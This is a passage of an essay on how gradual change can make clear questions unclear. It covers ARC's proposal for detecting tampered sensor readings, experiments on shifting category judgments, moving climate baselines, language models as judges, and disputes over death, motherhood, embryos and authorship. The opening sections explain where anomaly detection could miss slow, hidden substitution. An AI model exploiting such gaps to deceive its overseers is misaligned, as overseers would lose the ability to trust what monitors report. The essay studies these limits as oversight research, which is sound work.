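Christiano and colleagues discuss open replacement using the example of a ship that looks the same after many years of repairs because people tend to choose similar parts. They say they do not much care whether it is the same ship. That seems right for ships, but it is harder to accept for Ann, because the argument for narrow elicitation depends on knowing whether people are alive.

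ARC acknowledges a related problem that arises if nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the training cases. If the AI later stops a robber with a clever new defense, the diamond appears safe for an abnormal reason, and the test may flag the defense as readily as it would flag tampering. ARC's tentative remedy is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI has stopped the robber, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there. A robber who has taken the diamond must fool the camera and also the plate. The researchers would therefore look for the common cause of the two normal readings and check that it also produces the readings in the new case.

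This remedy might well prevent false alarms about new defenses, but it would probably pass Ann as well, because in week 100 her speech, memories and hand movements all have a common source in the devices in her skull, as they once had in her brain. The remedy would distinguish her from a puppet worked by several forgers, but it would not tell her family whether the common source is still Ann, which is what they wanted to know.

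### Slight influences and random ones

The length of time the question covers matters a lot. Christiano and colleagues want to ask why someone on camera looks the same as the person who was there *yesterday*. A detector could measure how much of a person's behavior the ordinary story fails to explain, and sound an alarm at 1%. If new technology adds 0.01 percentage points a day, comparing each day with the day before will never set off the alarm, but comparing it with the first day will do so after 100 days. After 10,000 days, the ordinary story will explain none of the person's behavior.

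Asking about an object's history works well for a question such as "has anyone ever replaced a part of this?", because once the answer is yes it stays yes. It works less well when each change is too small to count as an event. A chair loses and gains atoms all day, and nobody can say how many atoms someone must change before something has happened to the chair. The sorites argument can then start again with "nothing has happened to it" in place of "it is the same chair".

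Christiano and colleagues also exempt some influences altogether. In their example, tiny robots fill Bob's brain. Alice asks him to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says "7" because the machines altered the electrical field in a neuron. The AI may attribute his choice to randomness, because Alice expected no other explanation and the chemistry of tiny machines is no more mysterious to her than the chemistry of neurons. The AI also does not have to mention machines that could influence Bob's neurons but are not doing much yet. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", her explanation is that he knows the answer and is being honest. If a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain now works out the answer and makes him say it, the AI must not tell her that he said it because he learned it in school.

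This concession follows from limiting the AI to questions people understand, but it means drift can begin without being reported. A whole population could acquire such machines while every honest AI described their effects as chance. Effects that look random one at a time may also add up. Suppose the machines raise the probability that Bob takes the left of two equally attractive options from 50% to 51%. Over 100 choices he will take it about once more than expected, which is too small a difference to notice when the standard deviation is 5. Over 10,000 choices he will take it about 100 times more, or two standard deviations. The long record would give Alice some reason for suspicion even though no single choice did. Christiano and colleagues leave such influences to a different method, partly because the influences may change the people who do the judging.

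### When new technology becomes ordinary

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (1980), David Lewis met the same difficulty with "ordinary" when he asked what it takes to see. He imagines a blind man with electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a certain landscape whenever a light meter on his head registers enough light. By chance, the man is facing just such a landscape. The scene causes an accurate experience, but he does not see it. One could require the standard process, in which light reaches the retina and a signal travels up the optic nerve. But that would also exclude people with a prosthetic eye made of a camera, a computer and electrodes, and Lewis thinks they would clearly see.

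It is also unclear what makes a process standard. If the standard process is the most common one, then whether you can see depends on how many other people have eyes like yours, which Lewis calls absurd. He notes that one could avoid this by fixing the standard as the process that is in fact usual, but then a person with a prosthetic eye would never count as seeing, however common such eyes became.

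The same choice arises in ARC's proposal, where its consequences can be calculated. Suppose that in a reference set of trusted cases, an appearance comes about for *N* separate reasons with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. ARC calls a set *S* of these reasons "plausibly good" if

Σ*p*ₖ (over the reasons in *S*) ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ*p*ₖ (over all *N* reasons),

where ε is a small allowance for tampering that nobody noticed. A new case is suspect if some plausibly good set fails to explain it. It follows that a reason is suspect as long as it accounts for no more than a share ε of the reference set, because the remaining reasons are then still plausibly good without it. This makes rare but harmless reasons suspect too, as ARC points out.

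Let ε be one in a thousand, and let the reference set consist of people who appear healthy. If researchers fix the set before anyone has a brain device, everyone whose apparent health depends on such a device will always be suspect. If they update the set every year, the devices will stop being suspect once more than one in a thousand people in it depend on them, even if nobody hides anything.

Lawmakers sometimes make this kind of update deliberately. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records the June approval of new rules for gene-edited plants. The European Commission explains that regulators will judge plants by their final genetic characteristics rather than by the method that produced them. If a plant has only limited changes that could also have come from conventional breeding, regulators will treat it much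 like a conventional plant, unless it tolerates herbicides or kills insects. The question of whether someone edited a strawberry plant still has a clear answer, but it will often matter much less if the answer is yes.

Lewis's own solution drops the standard process and counts someone as seeing if a different scene would have produced a correspondingly different experience. The prosthetic eye passes this test and the light meter fails it. A photograph taped over the lens of a security camera also fails, because it would show a diamond whether or not there was one. This test is better than ARC's for a world with new technology, since it needs no list of approved mechanisms. But it does need a clear fact for the appearance to depend on, such as whether a landscape is there. In week 50, "would the patient talk differently if she were not alive?" is no clearer than "is she alive?"

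### Tracing the history back

The strawberry test still applies even if every plant from before the change has died, because those plants did exist. An AI with good records could say so, although people might no longer be able to check.

A clear beginning followed by ordinary steps does not guarantee a clear end. Every hen hatched from an egg laid by a bird very like her, yet her distant ancestors include dinosaurs. If growers go on selecting strawberry seeds for ten thousand seasons, they may end up with a fruit that is neither clearly a strawberry nor clearly something else, even though each plant grew from the seed of another and the first was unmistakably a strawberry plant. The same could be true of our distant descendants, who might differ greatly from us even though every child was much like its parents.

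Some things will have no such chain. If engineers create a mind that has only ever run on a computer, its history leads back to the engineers and their machines, not to an earlier mind of the same kind whose health anyone knew how to judge.

Asking about causes is therefore a good defense against drift that depends on deception, including slow substitution, if the question covers the whole period and the influence doesn't look like noise. When people change things openly, asking about causes gives them an accurate history, but they still have to decide what it means. The test flags Ann's first device if the standard for what is ordinary is fixed, but may never flag anything if that standard changes along with medicine. Neither version is designed to detect when it becomes unclear whether she is alive.

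## Do people notice a slow change in what a word applies to?

If no detector can identify the week in which "Is Ann alive?" stops having a clear answer, her family will have to notice it themselves. They could miss it in two ways. Each week might look so much like the last that they never see how far Ann has changed. Or they might see how far she has changed but gradually loosen what they count as "alive", so that she always qualifies. Experiments on these failures have had mixed results, and the one that seemed to show the danger of slow change most directly has not held up.

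### Colors shown in order

The closest laboratory match to a sorites series is a row of color patches that runs from blue to green in very small steps. People judge the patches one at a time, in order. Someone who starts at a clear blue and finishes at a clear green has to switch words somewhere, and researchers compare that point with where someone going from green to blue switches.

If people are slow to give up a word, they will still call a patch in the middle "blue" when they come from the blue end and "green" when they come from the green end. Psychologists call this hysteresis. In the opposite pattern, enhanced contrast, people give up the word early, so someone coming from the blue end already calls the same patch "green". Hysteresis would be bad for Ann's family, who would go on saying "alive" well into the weeks that a fresh observer would call unclear. With enhanced contrast, they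 would start to doubt before a fresh observer did.

Both patterns occur. Diana Raffman ran an experiment of this kind with Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown, and in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* she reports finding hysteresis and enhanced contrast in ordinary speakers when only the order of the patches changed. In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley looked for hysteresis but mainly found the reverse, early switching.

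It is not clear what decides between the two patterns, but it may depend on what people compare each patch with. Hampton, Estes and Simmons, in *Comparison and Contrast in Perceptual Categorization*, showed people pairs of colors and found that their category for one color moved away from that of the other. The same happened with pictures of familiar kinds of object, but only when the second item was relevant to categorizing the first. The way neighboring colors alter each other's appearance did not explain the effect. Someone who keeps the first blue patch in mind may therefore find later ones less blue than they would look alone, while someone who thinks only of the previous patch has little to contrast with.

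In both patterns, the order of the colors affects where people switch from one word to the other, but they do switch. They don't keep saying "blue" all the way to green, as the sorites argument implies they should. This is mildly reassuring about Ann, although people learn what blue and green look like long before any experiment, and nobody has a lifetime's practice in judging brains made partly of devices.

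### When clear examples become rare

People's standards can also shift when the cases come in no particular order. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, for half a second each, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colors ranged from very purple to very blue. At first, half the dots came from the bluer half of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards. By the last 200 dots, these students called some shades blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing an even mixture did not shift in this way.

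The effect was hard to prevent. In an experiment with 39 students, it appeared even though the experimenters told those in the declining group that blue dots would become less common. In a further experiment with 91 students, the experimenters told some to answer consistently, and gave others the same instruction plus the chance of a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. Both groups still shifted. In the statistical model, the estimated shift was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus.

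Levari and colleagues then replaced the dots with harder questions. In an experiment with 48 students, those who saw threatening faces become rarer began to see more neutral faces as threats. Another 84 students acted as an ethics board and read 240 short research proposals. For some of them, clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, and these students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching.

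This could affect oversight in either direction. If the world keeps getting safer, people who look for harm may go on finding it because they start to count things they used to ignore. Levari and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, which is relevant to a world that is getting worse. Among its 22 students, those who saw blue dots become *more* common called fewer of the in-between dots blue. If most people's health became doubtful, overseers might similarly stop counting the milder cases as unhealthy, without anyone deceiving them.

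People's judgments seem to shift whether a change is slow or sudden. In one experiment with 37 students, the share of blue dots fell gradually for some and dropped from 50% to 6% at once for others, and the two groups' judgments shifted by about the same amount. The students' standard apparently moved towards whatever they had seen recently. But the comparison used the last 200 of 800 dots, long after the sudden drop, so it shows that people adjust to an abrupt change and leaves open whether they noticed it when it happened.

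The effect has limits, since people who search for rare things, such as tumors in scans, usually make the opposite mistake and miss them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile the two results and found that feedback matters. Nobody told the students in the dot experiments whether they were right, and their idea of blue widened. When people get feedback after each answer, they can instead become more reluctant to say "yes". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, point out that targets make up well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, so a small change in readiness to say "yes" can matter a great deal.

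Experiments without feedback are the better guide to drift, because nothing can show Ann's family that they were wrong about a borderline week, the way a biopsy can show a radiologist that she missed a tumor. Feedback on the clear cases might still help them, or it might carry over in ways they don't expect. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that the amount of disease people saw in one set of images, and the feedback they got on it, had lasting effects on their later decisions.

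Albrecht and Spektor review other exceptions in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. The shift seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that what people have learned about a subject can override the general tendency. It also shrinks or disappears if the rare category becomes more extreme as it becomes rarer. For example, if the few remaining blue dots are bluer than any before, the in-between dots don't start to look blue. Seeing an unmistakable example now and then does not prevent the shift, since it occurred in the original experiment even though the students still saw some very blue dots. Albrecht and Spektor also think it is unclear whether the shift lasts or is a temporary effect of what people have just seen.

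Some words widen in meaning over decades. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes the psychologist Nick Haslam's argument that "bullying", "trauma", "prejudice" and "mental disorder" have come to cover more, in societies where life appears to be getting safer. This is what one would expect from the dot experiments. But many people have argued openly for using these words more broadly, so people may have noticed the change.

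### Jars of pennies

For years, the most direct comparison of slow and sudden change was Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). They showed 76 people photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with somebody's estimate of the amount. Participants could reject the estimate and earn nothing, or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth and earn 4% of the estimate. A check had a one-in-ten chance of catching a bad approval, which would cost them $5.

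Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. Everyone then judged the same six inflated estimates. Those who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of them on average, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. Unlike "alive", "accurate" had a sharp boundary here, at an error of 10%. The slowly rising estimates crossed it in the fourth round, when the jar held $10.01 and the estimate was $11.21.

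In a second experiment, 74 people approved or rejected estimates and then also made their own. Those who had seen the slow rise guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen the jump guessed $10.23. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the slow rise changed what people believed, but much less than it changed what they were willing to approve.

These results are now weak evidence. On Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers account for the data in papers they wrote with Francesca Gino, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original result. He added that he had never had access to the raw data and no longer stands by the paper's claims. The failed replication removes the main reason for thinking that people notice slow misconduct less well than sudden misconduct,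 though it does not prove that they notice both equally well.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports a related finding about people's own behavior. People cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions when their opportunities to cheat started small and gradually grew. Reeck (2025), in *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default*, still lists gradual change among the suggested reasons why people stop applying their moral standards to themselves. But people who give in to temptation may know what they are doing, so the finding is a poor guide to whether an observer with nothing to gain would notice the change.

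### Weather and the moving baseline

Slow change over years is much harder to study because researchers can't assign people to experience it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied changes in local temperature instead. Some American counties had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, and the amount varied by time of year. The researchers took 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week were about the weather.

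People posted more when the temperature was unusual for the place and season, but only while that temperature was new to them. Once a cold season had been colder than in the 1980s for more than five years in a row, that degree of cold no longer drew extra comment. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, although those estimates were less precise. The pattern is consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

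A little arithmetic shows why this hides a steady trend. Suppose the climate warms by *r* degrees a year and people compare each year with the average of the period from two to eight years earlier. If every year in that period counts equally, its middle is five years ago, so

apparent warming = 5*r*, however long the trend has lasted,

while the warming since the start is *rt* after *t* years. At 0.05°C a year, people would always feel that the weather was about a quarter of a degree warmer than normal. After 80 years it would really be 4°C warmer than when they began. Ann's family would be in the same position if their idea of how she normally is were always five weeks old. Whether it was week 10 or week 90, they would be looking at someone with five more devices than normal.

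Moore and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation with 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions. The warming over this century is very large against a fixed baseline of 1981 to 2010, but only slightly above zero against the moving baseline. With the moving baseline, 26% of years are cooler than people would expect.

People might have stopped remarking on extreme temperatures because they had learned to cope with them. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Bad weather still lowered people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, long after they had stopped talking about it. This may be the most useful result for oversight, though Twitter posts measure feelings only roughly. The answer to "Is this normal?" became yes while the harm continued, whereas a question about the harm itself would have shown no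 such improvement.

How often people post about the weather is also an imperfect measure of how they judge it. Someone may know that winters used to be colder but be tired of saying so. According to Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*, the study does not show whether the loss of interest affects people's views on climate change, which also depend on things such as their politics.

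### A lake that freezes or does not

How a trend is presented also affects how large people think it is. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu and colleagues showed 799 people the history of a fictional town, either as a chart of winter temperatures or as a record of whether the lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong. People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, by 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate difference. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures, as the researchers explain in Springer Nature Communities' *Informing the Boiling Frog*.

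A follow-up with 398 people suggests why. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely on the year it happened. The researchers call the shift an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual. So yes-or-no data may help people notice a slow change by making it seem sudden.

Ann's family could keep such a record by asking each week whether she recognizes her sister or can find her way home. They would easily notice a run of yeses turning into a run of noes. But a yes-or-no question helps only if the answer changes, and an AI might answer "yes" to "Is she alive?" every week. The family would need to ask about events that will stop happening before the important question becomes unclear. If Ann's devices work perfectly, there may be no such events.

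Everyone in these experiments also saw the whole history at once, so they could always compare later years with the early ones. People who live through a change have to remember the early years or look them up.

### From one session to many years

Real change could be easier or harder to notice than change in a laboratory series. A participant sees hundreds of dots in one session and can rely only on memory. Over several years memory is worse, but people also have photographs, medical records and each other. An aunt who visits Ann in week 5 and again in week 85 will compare two very different conditions, even if the people who see Ann every day have noticed nothing.

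The dots also differ from one another in only one respect. Ann's memory, temperament and brain tissue may change at different rates, so her family would have to decide what to compare as well as how far back to look. And participants have no reason to want a dot to be blue, whereas Ann's family badly want her to be alive. The laboratory results are good evidence that standards can move without people intending it, but weak evidence about how far a family, a hospital or a government would let them move over ten years. Experiments with dots also can't settle whether such a shift would change what people value.

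### Language models as judges

A language model could read Ann's entire record every week and compare her with how she was at the start. This would remove the problem of memory, but the model would still have to recognize a borderline case and report it as one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that the usual way of using models as judges works against this. People give the model a set of criteria and ask for a score or a label, and it has to supply one even if the criteria do not settle the case. The result appears to follow from the criteria, but the model has made a choice that people might have wanted to discuss.

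Allowing "can't decide" as an answer is an obvious remedy. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compares models with 1,346 people who had that option when judging whether a term covered a particular case. About 30 people judged each of the 138 cases, so the researchers could see how divided they were and test whether a model's probability for "covered" rose and fell with the share of people who said yes. The paper concludes that large-scale training on text does not by itself prepare models to judge the ordinary meaning of words. A 50% probability from a model is therefore not a reliable sign that people would be evenly divided.

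Asking for degrees also has problems. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, turned ten words such as "slightly" and "somewhat" into numbers. The model gave different words similar numbers, and the context affected the number more than the word did. The paper did not compare the model with people, who may do the same. Still, if one model reports each week that Ann is "slightly" less like herself and another model has to add up the reports, the total may mean very little.

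These experiments use separate cases, so they do not show whether a language model would switch early or late in an ordered series. Albrecht and Spektor trained a much simpler neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. Unlike the students Levari tested, the network became less likely to put a given item in the rare category. It correctly classified only 61% of the rare items but almost all of the common ones. The network had learned from correct labels, which may be why it behaved more like people who receive feedback. Large language models also learn in other ways, so they could behave differently.

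Models and people agree more about specific attributes than about overall verdicts. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), which used mostly contested comparisons, the majority of models matched the majority of people on 54 of 55 attribute judgments but only 13 of 22 overall verdicts. People also agreed with one another more about attributes. In a case about setting a reminder, their agreement was 1.0 on the attributes and 0.43 overall. A model and Ann's family might agree about what she remembers and how her temperament has changed since week 1, and still disagree about whether she is alive.

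## Has ordinary technology already made clear questions unclear?

Hospitals have had patients a little like Ann since the 1950s. Their hearts were beating and their skin was warm because a ventilator was pushing air into their lungs, but their brains had permanently stopped working. Doctors could describe their condition in detail and still disagree about whether the patients were alive. Doctors used ventilators to save lives, and unintentionally made this question harder to answer.

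The philosopher Friedrich Waismann explained in the 1940s why we should expect such surprises. In a passage that Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann says that we define gold by contrasting it with other metals, which is enough for our present needs, and overlook the other directions in which we have not defined it. Someone might find a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off an unknown kind of radiation. Our definition would not settle whether to call it gold, because nobody had thought of the possibility. Waismann used the term *open texture* for the way words leave such unforeseen cases undecided.

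"Gold" has open texture because its meaning has gaps that we can't close ahead of time, since we don't know where they are. This differs slightly from having borderline cases, as "tall" does, because we already know what is unsettled about "tall" and could settle it by choosing a number of centimeters. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. That distinction matters for the hospital cases, because a doctor may be unsure whether anything in a patient's brain still works, or may be sure that nothing does and unsure whether the patient is dead.

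Philosophers of technology now study such cases as *conceptual disruption*. Hopster and Löhr distinguish gaps, where no existing concept fits a new thing, from overlaps, where incompatible concepts both fit it. They also describe misalignments, where a concept still applies but using it no longer fits well with people's values. *What is conceptual disruption?* argues that disruption is more than uncertainty about when to apply a word, and defines it as an interruption in a concept's normal functioning. Doctors, for example, use the concept "dead" to decide when to stop treatment, and relatives use it to decide when to hold a funeral. Hopster and Löhr say that repairing a disrupted concept is mainly meant to preserve its function, and that improving it is secondary.

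### Is this person dead?

Before ventilators, the heart and the brain failed together. A brain without blood dies, and a body whose brain has stopped does not breathe, so its heart soon stops too. A doctor with a stethoscope did not have to know whether death meant the failure of the heart or of the brain. Ventilators allowed the heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* points out that heart-lung machines also allowed the brain to survive without a heartbeat, since they kept blood flowing while surgeons stopped the heart.

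In 1959 two French doctors, Mollaret and Goulon, described patients on ventilators who had no reflexes and no measurable brain activity. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes such patients as dead by one measure and alive by another, which Hopster and Löhr would call an overlap. This left their doctors and relatives without guidance about what to do.

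Even so, the old answer to when someone had died was never perfectly sharp. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes dying as a biological process with many intermediate stages, and the single moment of death as something society needs for its own purposes. People used to pass through the intermediate stages quickly, so the vagueness seldom mattered. Ventilators kept some patients in those stages long enough that someone had to make decisions about them.

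In 1968, a Harvard committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as death. Its criteria included no reflexes, no unaided breathing and no electrical activity in the brain. The committee's main reasons were practical. Caring for these patients was a burden on families and hospitals, and American law had no settled way to take a living patient off a ventilator until 1976. Surgeons also wanted organs that still had a blood supply. Classifying the patients as dead solved both problems. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that a new definition of death also needed a coherent account of why the failure of one organ is the death of the whole organism.

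Courts faced the question before any legislature did. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had been admitted about twenty hours earlier with a brain hemorrhage from a fall. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead when they operated. No American court had accepted that reasoning before.

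State legislatures meanwhile tried several legal definitions of death. Kansas passed the first law in 1970, at the request of a transplant program. It included one definition based on the heart and lungs and another based on the brain, and critics worried that this set up two kinds of death, one of them for organ donors. In 1975 the American Bar Association proposed a definition that mentioned only the brain, although doctors pronounced the vast majority of people dead by checking their circulation. By 1980 state laws differed enough that a patient who was legally dead in one state could be legally alive in another.

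The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, a model law for states to copy, was meant to end this. Under the act, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". By Clinton's count, it is now law in thirty-seven states. She argues that it succeeded because its drafters left the philosophy out. Robert Veatch wanted to count the permanent loss of consciousness as death, even in someone who still breathed. Paul Byrne and his co-authors would not call anyone dead whose brain had stopped working but had not been destroyed. The whole-brain standard lay between these positions, and enough doctors and lawyers could accept it. The presidential commission that promoted the act acknowledged that more philosophical precision might reduce support for it.

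The gaps it left have since caused trouble. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) reports studies in which up to half of the patients who met the standard medical tests for brain death still had a hypothalamus that released enough of one hormone to regulate their water balance. They had not lost *all* functions of the brain, so on a plain reading of the law they were alive. Most neurologists regard this as unimportant, but some judges have disagreed.

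The word "irreversible" has proved just as awkward. Bernat calls a loss of function irreversible if nobody can restore it, and permanent if it will not restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. Doctors usually declare a donor dead about five minutes after circulation stops, when the loss is permanent but may not be irreversible. Alexander Capron, who directed the commission's staff, told Bernat that they had not noticed the difference and had written "irreversible" when they meant "permanent".

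The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for the states, began trying to revise the act at the start of the 2020s and gave up in 2023, although three of the officials who ran the revision call it paused in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024). *The Enigma of Brain Death* attributes the failure to the discovery that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. The original act relied on evidence that the body soon fails without the brain. NYU Langone describes a survey in which patient groups wanted doctors to get the family's consent before turning off a ventilator, while medical organizations opposed this. New Jersey has let families reject brain death on religious grounds since 1991, so whether a patient is legally dead still depends partly on the state.

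The newest dispute, described in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), concerns a way of recovering organs after the heart has stopped. A family decides to withdraw treatment, the patient's circulation stops, and doctors declare death. Minutes later, surgeons clamp the vessels that lead to the head, and doctors attach a pump that sends blood through the other organs again. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues that the donor is then no longer dead. Her argument is strong if death by this standard means only that nobody will try to restart the circulation, since the doctors then restart it. Raymond Lynch, the federal official in charge of transplantation, replies that the procedure is ethical and, if done properly, safe.

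In a few cases, blood seems to have reached the brain. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), a notice from the network that runs American organ donation, calls verified reports of this extremely rare. HRSA's later *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* tells teams not to give donors paralyzing drugs, which could hide signs of life, and to return a donor to the original doctors if any signs appear. The network's board approved the first national rules on November 6, 2026, to take effect a month later. Surgeons must cut the vessels to the head as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past the clamps drains away. This leaves the meaning of "dead" unclear, but it changes the patient's body so that someone whose status is disputed under the circulation standard will at least not regain any brain function.

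### Who is the mother?

Roman lawyers had a maxim that the mother is always certain. This was true as long as the woman who gave birth had to be the woman whose egg it was. The first child conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in 1978, and by the mid-1980s doctors could place an embryo made from one woman's egg in another woman's womb. Either woman could then be called the mother, even though everyone involved knew exactly what had happened.

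In 1990 Anna Johnson gave birth in California to a child made from the egg and sperm of Crispina and Mark Calvert, who had agreed to pay her $10,000. Johnson and the Calverts had fallen out by then, and both women claimed the child. State law let a woman prove she was the mother either by having given birth or by genetic evidence, so each woman had a valid proof. In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the Supreme Court of California decided that a child could have only one natural mother, and chose Crispina Calvert because she had set out to have the child and raise it as her own. Justice Joyce Kennard dissented, arguing that the decision should depend on which woman's care was better for the child.

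A year later, an Ohio court rejected the test of intention and used genetics instead. Britain had already passed a law in 1990 under which the mother is the woman who carries the child, "and no other woman". So three children with the same history could have had different legal mothers in California, Ohio and Britain, even if everyone agreed on the biological facts.

Outside the courtroom, people mostly solved the problem by distinguishing the genetic mother from the gestational or birth mother. It is usually clear who each of these is. That doesn't settle who takes the baby home, so the law decides that separately. In Britain, a court can transfer parenthood from the woman who gave birth to the couple who asked her to carry the child. California later dropped the assumption that had forced its judges to choose one mother. In 2005 its Supreme Court ruled that twins had two legal mothers,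 the woman who had supplied the eggs and her partner, who had carried the twins.

Here the features separated in one large step, much as in Armstrong's examples of model splintering. A smaller step followed when British doctors began using a third person's egg for its mitochondria to prevent some inherited diseases. They reported the first eight births in 2025. Under British law this donor is not a parent, and few people would dispute that, because mitochondria carry only about 0.1 percent of a person's DNA. If a technique mixed the eggs of two women more evenly, "genetic mother" would need redefining too.

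### Is this an embryo?

In vitro fertilization also put human embryos in laboratory dishes, which raised the question of how long researchers could keep them there. An American ethics board suggested 14 days in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. Parliament made it law in 1990. An embryo develops continuously, but at about 14 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, which marks where the body's axis will be. After roughly this point, the embryo can no longer split into twins. The Warnock committee thought the public needed a precise limit and chose a defensible one, without claiming to have found the moment when a person begins.

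For many years the limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, then stopped because of the limit.

The definition of an embryo in a British law of 1990 is a clear example of open texture, because its drafters had not foreseen cloning. The law described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Six years later, scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell, without fertilization. In 2001 a British judge ruled that a cloned human embryo would fall outside the law. The House of Lords decided in 2003 that the law did cover it, reasoning that Parliament had meant to regulate embryos however people made them. Parliament rewrote the definition in 2008.

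Embryo models, which scientists make from stem cells without egg or sperm, are a harder case. The cells arrange themselves into something that looks like an early embryo. In 2021 two teams made models of the stage at which an embryo implants in the womb, and in 2023 a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel made one that resembled a 14-day embryo. A limit counted from fertilization has no clear starting point for these models, and a model may skip some of the early stages altogether. Researchers can also improve the models in small steps. If a poor model is clearly not an embryo and a perfect one would be, those steps form a sorites series between them, and research groups have a good scientific reason to keep improving their models.

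The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes the guidelines that most laboratories in the field follow. The 2021 guidelines treated models of the whole embryo more strictly than models of a part. The 2025 update dropped that distinction and required review, a scientific justification and a defined end point for every experiment on a three-dimensional model. The guidelines prohibit transferring a model to the womb of a human or an animal, or growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive. These rules do not depend on whether the models are embryos.

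Australian law treats any developing human entity with the potential to reach the primitive streak as an embryo, and the country's regulator decided that the embryo models made in 2021 met that definition. Australian teams therefore need an embryo license for work that laboratories in many other countries can do without one.

### Who wrote this?

The steps are smallest for authorship. A writer accepts a corrected spelling, then a suggested word, then the end of a sentence, and later asks for a whole paragraph and changes two words in it. The person clearly wrote the text at the start of this series but clearly did not by the end.

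American copyright law protects only the work of an author, so courts have had to decide when a person who uses a machine counts as one. In 1884 the US Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler later named his machine as the sole author of a picture. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 on the ground that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Since Thaler had claimed no creative part for himself, the judges did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author.

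In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office addressed works made partly by people and partly by AI. It concluded that prompts alone do not give people enough control over the output of current systems to make them its authors. People can claim what they add, select or rearrange, and using AI as an aid does not remove their rights in the rest of the work. The Office refused to register a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen had made with at least 624 prompts unless he gave up any claim to the parts the AI had generated. But it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had repeatedly selected areas for the AI to regenerate. That registration covers his selection and arrangement of the pieces.

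This method divides the work into parts and identifies who made each one. It works for a comic book with human text and generated pictures, but much less well for an essay in which a student and a language model have rewritten each other's sentences twenty times. People also have reasons other than copyright to ask who wrote something. A teacher who asks whether the student wrote the essay wants to know what the student can do, which a copyright registration would not show. Schools, publishers and employers are making their own rules, and no general answer seems likely soon.

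### What the repairs cost

A stipulated line gives quick answers to the people who have to act. The model law on death came twelve years after the Harvard report, and the British law on embryos came twelve years after the first birth by in vitro fertilization. Doctors and lawyers did most of the work in the first case, and a government committee and Parliament did most of it in the second. Both lines later ran into problems their drafters had not anticipated. Scientists undermined the 14-day limit on growing embryos by making embryo-like structures that have no day 1 from which to count.

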